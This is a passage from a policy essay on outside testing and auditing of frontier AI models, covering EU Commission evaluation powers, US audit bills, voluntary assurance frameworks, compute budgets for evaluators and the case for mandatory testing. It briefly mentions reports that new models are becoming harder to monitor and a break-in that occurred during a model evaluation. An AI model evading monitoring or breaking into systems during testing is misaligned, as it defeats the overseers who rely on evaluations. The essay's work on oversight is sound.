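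If the European Commission tests a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require up to the same access as the developer's employees, including the ability to inspect and change what the system is doing during a test. Most outside evaluators can only ask for such access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluation.

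A low rate limit can stretch long agent tests from days to weeks. The Commission could prevent this by setting a high enough minimum throughput in its decision, while an ordinary evaluator can only request one.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year, though having had one doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the best-qualified people will have such contracts because they learned the work by testing the labs' models. A developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

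If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that refused to cooperate with evaluators would therefore take a much larger risk in Europe than one that declined a voluntary test in Britain.

The usefulness of these powers depends on having enough staff to exercise them. In July 2026 the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They pointed to UK AISI, which recruits quickly and pays technical staff unusually well for a government body.

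The Commission also has trouble learning about incidents. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. Virkkunen told ECO that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An open letter that Uuk describes calls for the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute use.

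### Audits in the United States

American measures mostly concern whether an audit takes place and who may carry it out.

| Measure | Type | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State measure | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813, 2025 draft | State bill | The state approves private bodies that certify AI developers or models |
| California AB 1405, 2025 draft | State bill | AI auditors register with the state, and people can report misconduct |
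| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed federal law | National rules for the most advanced AI |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary agreement with six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

An annual audit, as in Illinois, suits things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or how staff report concerns, but it suits models less well. A lab that releases a new model every two months would release six between audits, and an auditor might be examining one that customers stopped using months earlier. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents and with automatic monitoring in between. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it stops applying when those conditions change.

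SB 813 resembles the licensing system that Fathom has proposed. In the 2025 draft, a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm its AI caused. That gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of auditors, which would help a lab or a regulator find them, though registration alone wouldn't show that an auditor can run a difficult hacking test. Bills can change a lot before a final vote, so these drafts are a better guide to California's approach than to any company's exact duties.

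California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face break-in, one of the most serious accidents of the year, happened during a test. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law did not require a report of it, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and excludes what a model does during an evaluation.

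Goyal and colleagues also note that some proposed federal laws would require audits of leading AI companies. The FRONTIER Act has little time left to pass, because pending bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce them. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That may improve the chances of a later bill, although President Trump could still veto it.

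For now, the federal government mostly relies on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump, which includes an outside auditor as one of its main elements. No court can enforce the accord, and it gives nobody the authority to decide whether OpenAI's four assessors have enough access to satisfy it.

### Two voluntary frameworks

Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that Transluce will use at OpenAI, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including requirements for independence, access and transparency. A common standard helps readers compare reports, because each evaluator has to answer the same questions about what it received. It could also help evaluators negotiate with labs. If most good evaluators refused work below the minimum, a lab would have trouble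 finding one that accepted less. But the standard is voluntary for both sides, and a small evaluator that needs the contract may accept worse terms.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. The similarly named AL1 to AL3 describe what access a tester has.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all the most advanced AI.
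- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would require the auditor to take still less on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that neither level was yet feasible.

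METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than OpenAI's four assessments do, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. But access alone doesn't determine the level. If METR had no time to check what Anthropic told it, the audit would still rely on Anthropic's unverified claims.

The levels would be useful in a law or contract because "independent audit" can mean anything from reading a company's own report to searching its systems. A government could, for example, require AAL-1 for AI it buys for a hospital and AAL-2 for military use. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into government purchasing, with stricter requirements where mistakes would do more harm. They also propose a nonprofit that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

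One list of what auditors may need to see includes how a company allocates compute. An auditor with those records could check claims such as OpenAI's 20% figure under each reasonable definition, without publishing the details.

### How much compute is adequate

Neither the EU's Code nor its regulation on the Commission's evaluations sets a minimum amount of compute for outside testers. The Code calls for an adequate budget, and the regulation lets the Commission choose a throughput case by case. The assurance levels don't set a minimum either, because they depend on what auditors can verify.

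Companies resisted even the general requirement. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register about a draft of the Code, objected that giving evaluators time, engineering support and compute budgets on request would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms" for outside testing. The final Code kept all three but changed "non-restrictive" access to "adequate" access.

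A fixed number of tokens would soon be too low for newer agents, and a high minimum would waste money on tests that need only short answers.

It would be better to tie the minimum to the lab's own testing. Outside evaluators could get at least the token limit per attempt that the in-house team used for the same risk, and enough attempts to detect behaviour that occurs at a stated rate. Detecting behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would take about 300 attempts. At UK AISI's average price, that would cost about $3,000 for each kind of test, a small expense for a leading lab. The AI Office could check compliance from the reports it already receives.

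This minimum would be too low if the in-house team had tested too little, so evaluators would also need a way to ask for more. They could cite the Code's rule about matching a realistic attacker, which the Commission could enforce.

### Should testing be mandatory?

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by the government or by bodies it licenses. The main weakness of voluntary testing had become clear in September, when UK AISI lost the chance to test new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could have avoided part of that problem without a law, but a legal duty would also bind competitors that don't want to be tested. It could give evaluators steadier work and make it harder for a lab to drop them after a bad report.

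One objection is that mandatory testing favours large companies. If outside testing cost $500,000 per model, that would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but 10% of the annual budget of a startup with $5 million. Anthropic could easily afford this, which is a reason to examine the details of any rule it supports.

A law can avoid most of this by covering only the most advanced models. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years unless the Commission updated it. The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for support or resources.

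The Code's exception for "similarly safe" models may help established labs more than newcomers. To use it, a developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built that model. A large lab can usually compare a minor new model with one of its own, but a newcomer has no earlier model and may have to rely on another developer's published weights or pay for a full evaluation. The AI Office could reduce this advantage by publishing a list of acceptable reference models with open weights.

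The shortage of testers is a harder problem. Suppose 15 companies each release four models a year that need outside testing, and a team of five spends 20 business days per model on each of the Code's four main risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Testing would then take 24,000 person-days a year, or about 110 people working 220 days each. The Commission's evaluation unit and METR together have fewer people than that, and many of their staff do other work. UK AISI is larger, but the EU can't require a British institute to test for it.

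The estimate depends heavily on how many releases need a full test. If only one model per company did, about 27 people would be enough. That seems achievable, and a mandatory system could start with those models and expand as licensed bodies trained more staff. Licensing hundreds of inexperienced testers at once would satisfy the law, but they might approve models without being able to tell whether a passing result came from a safe model or a badly run test.
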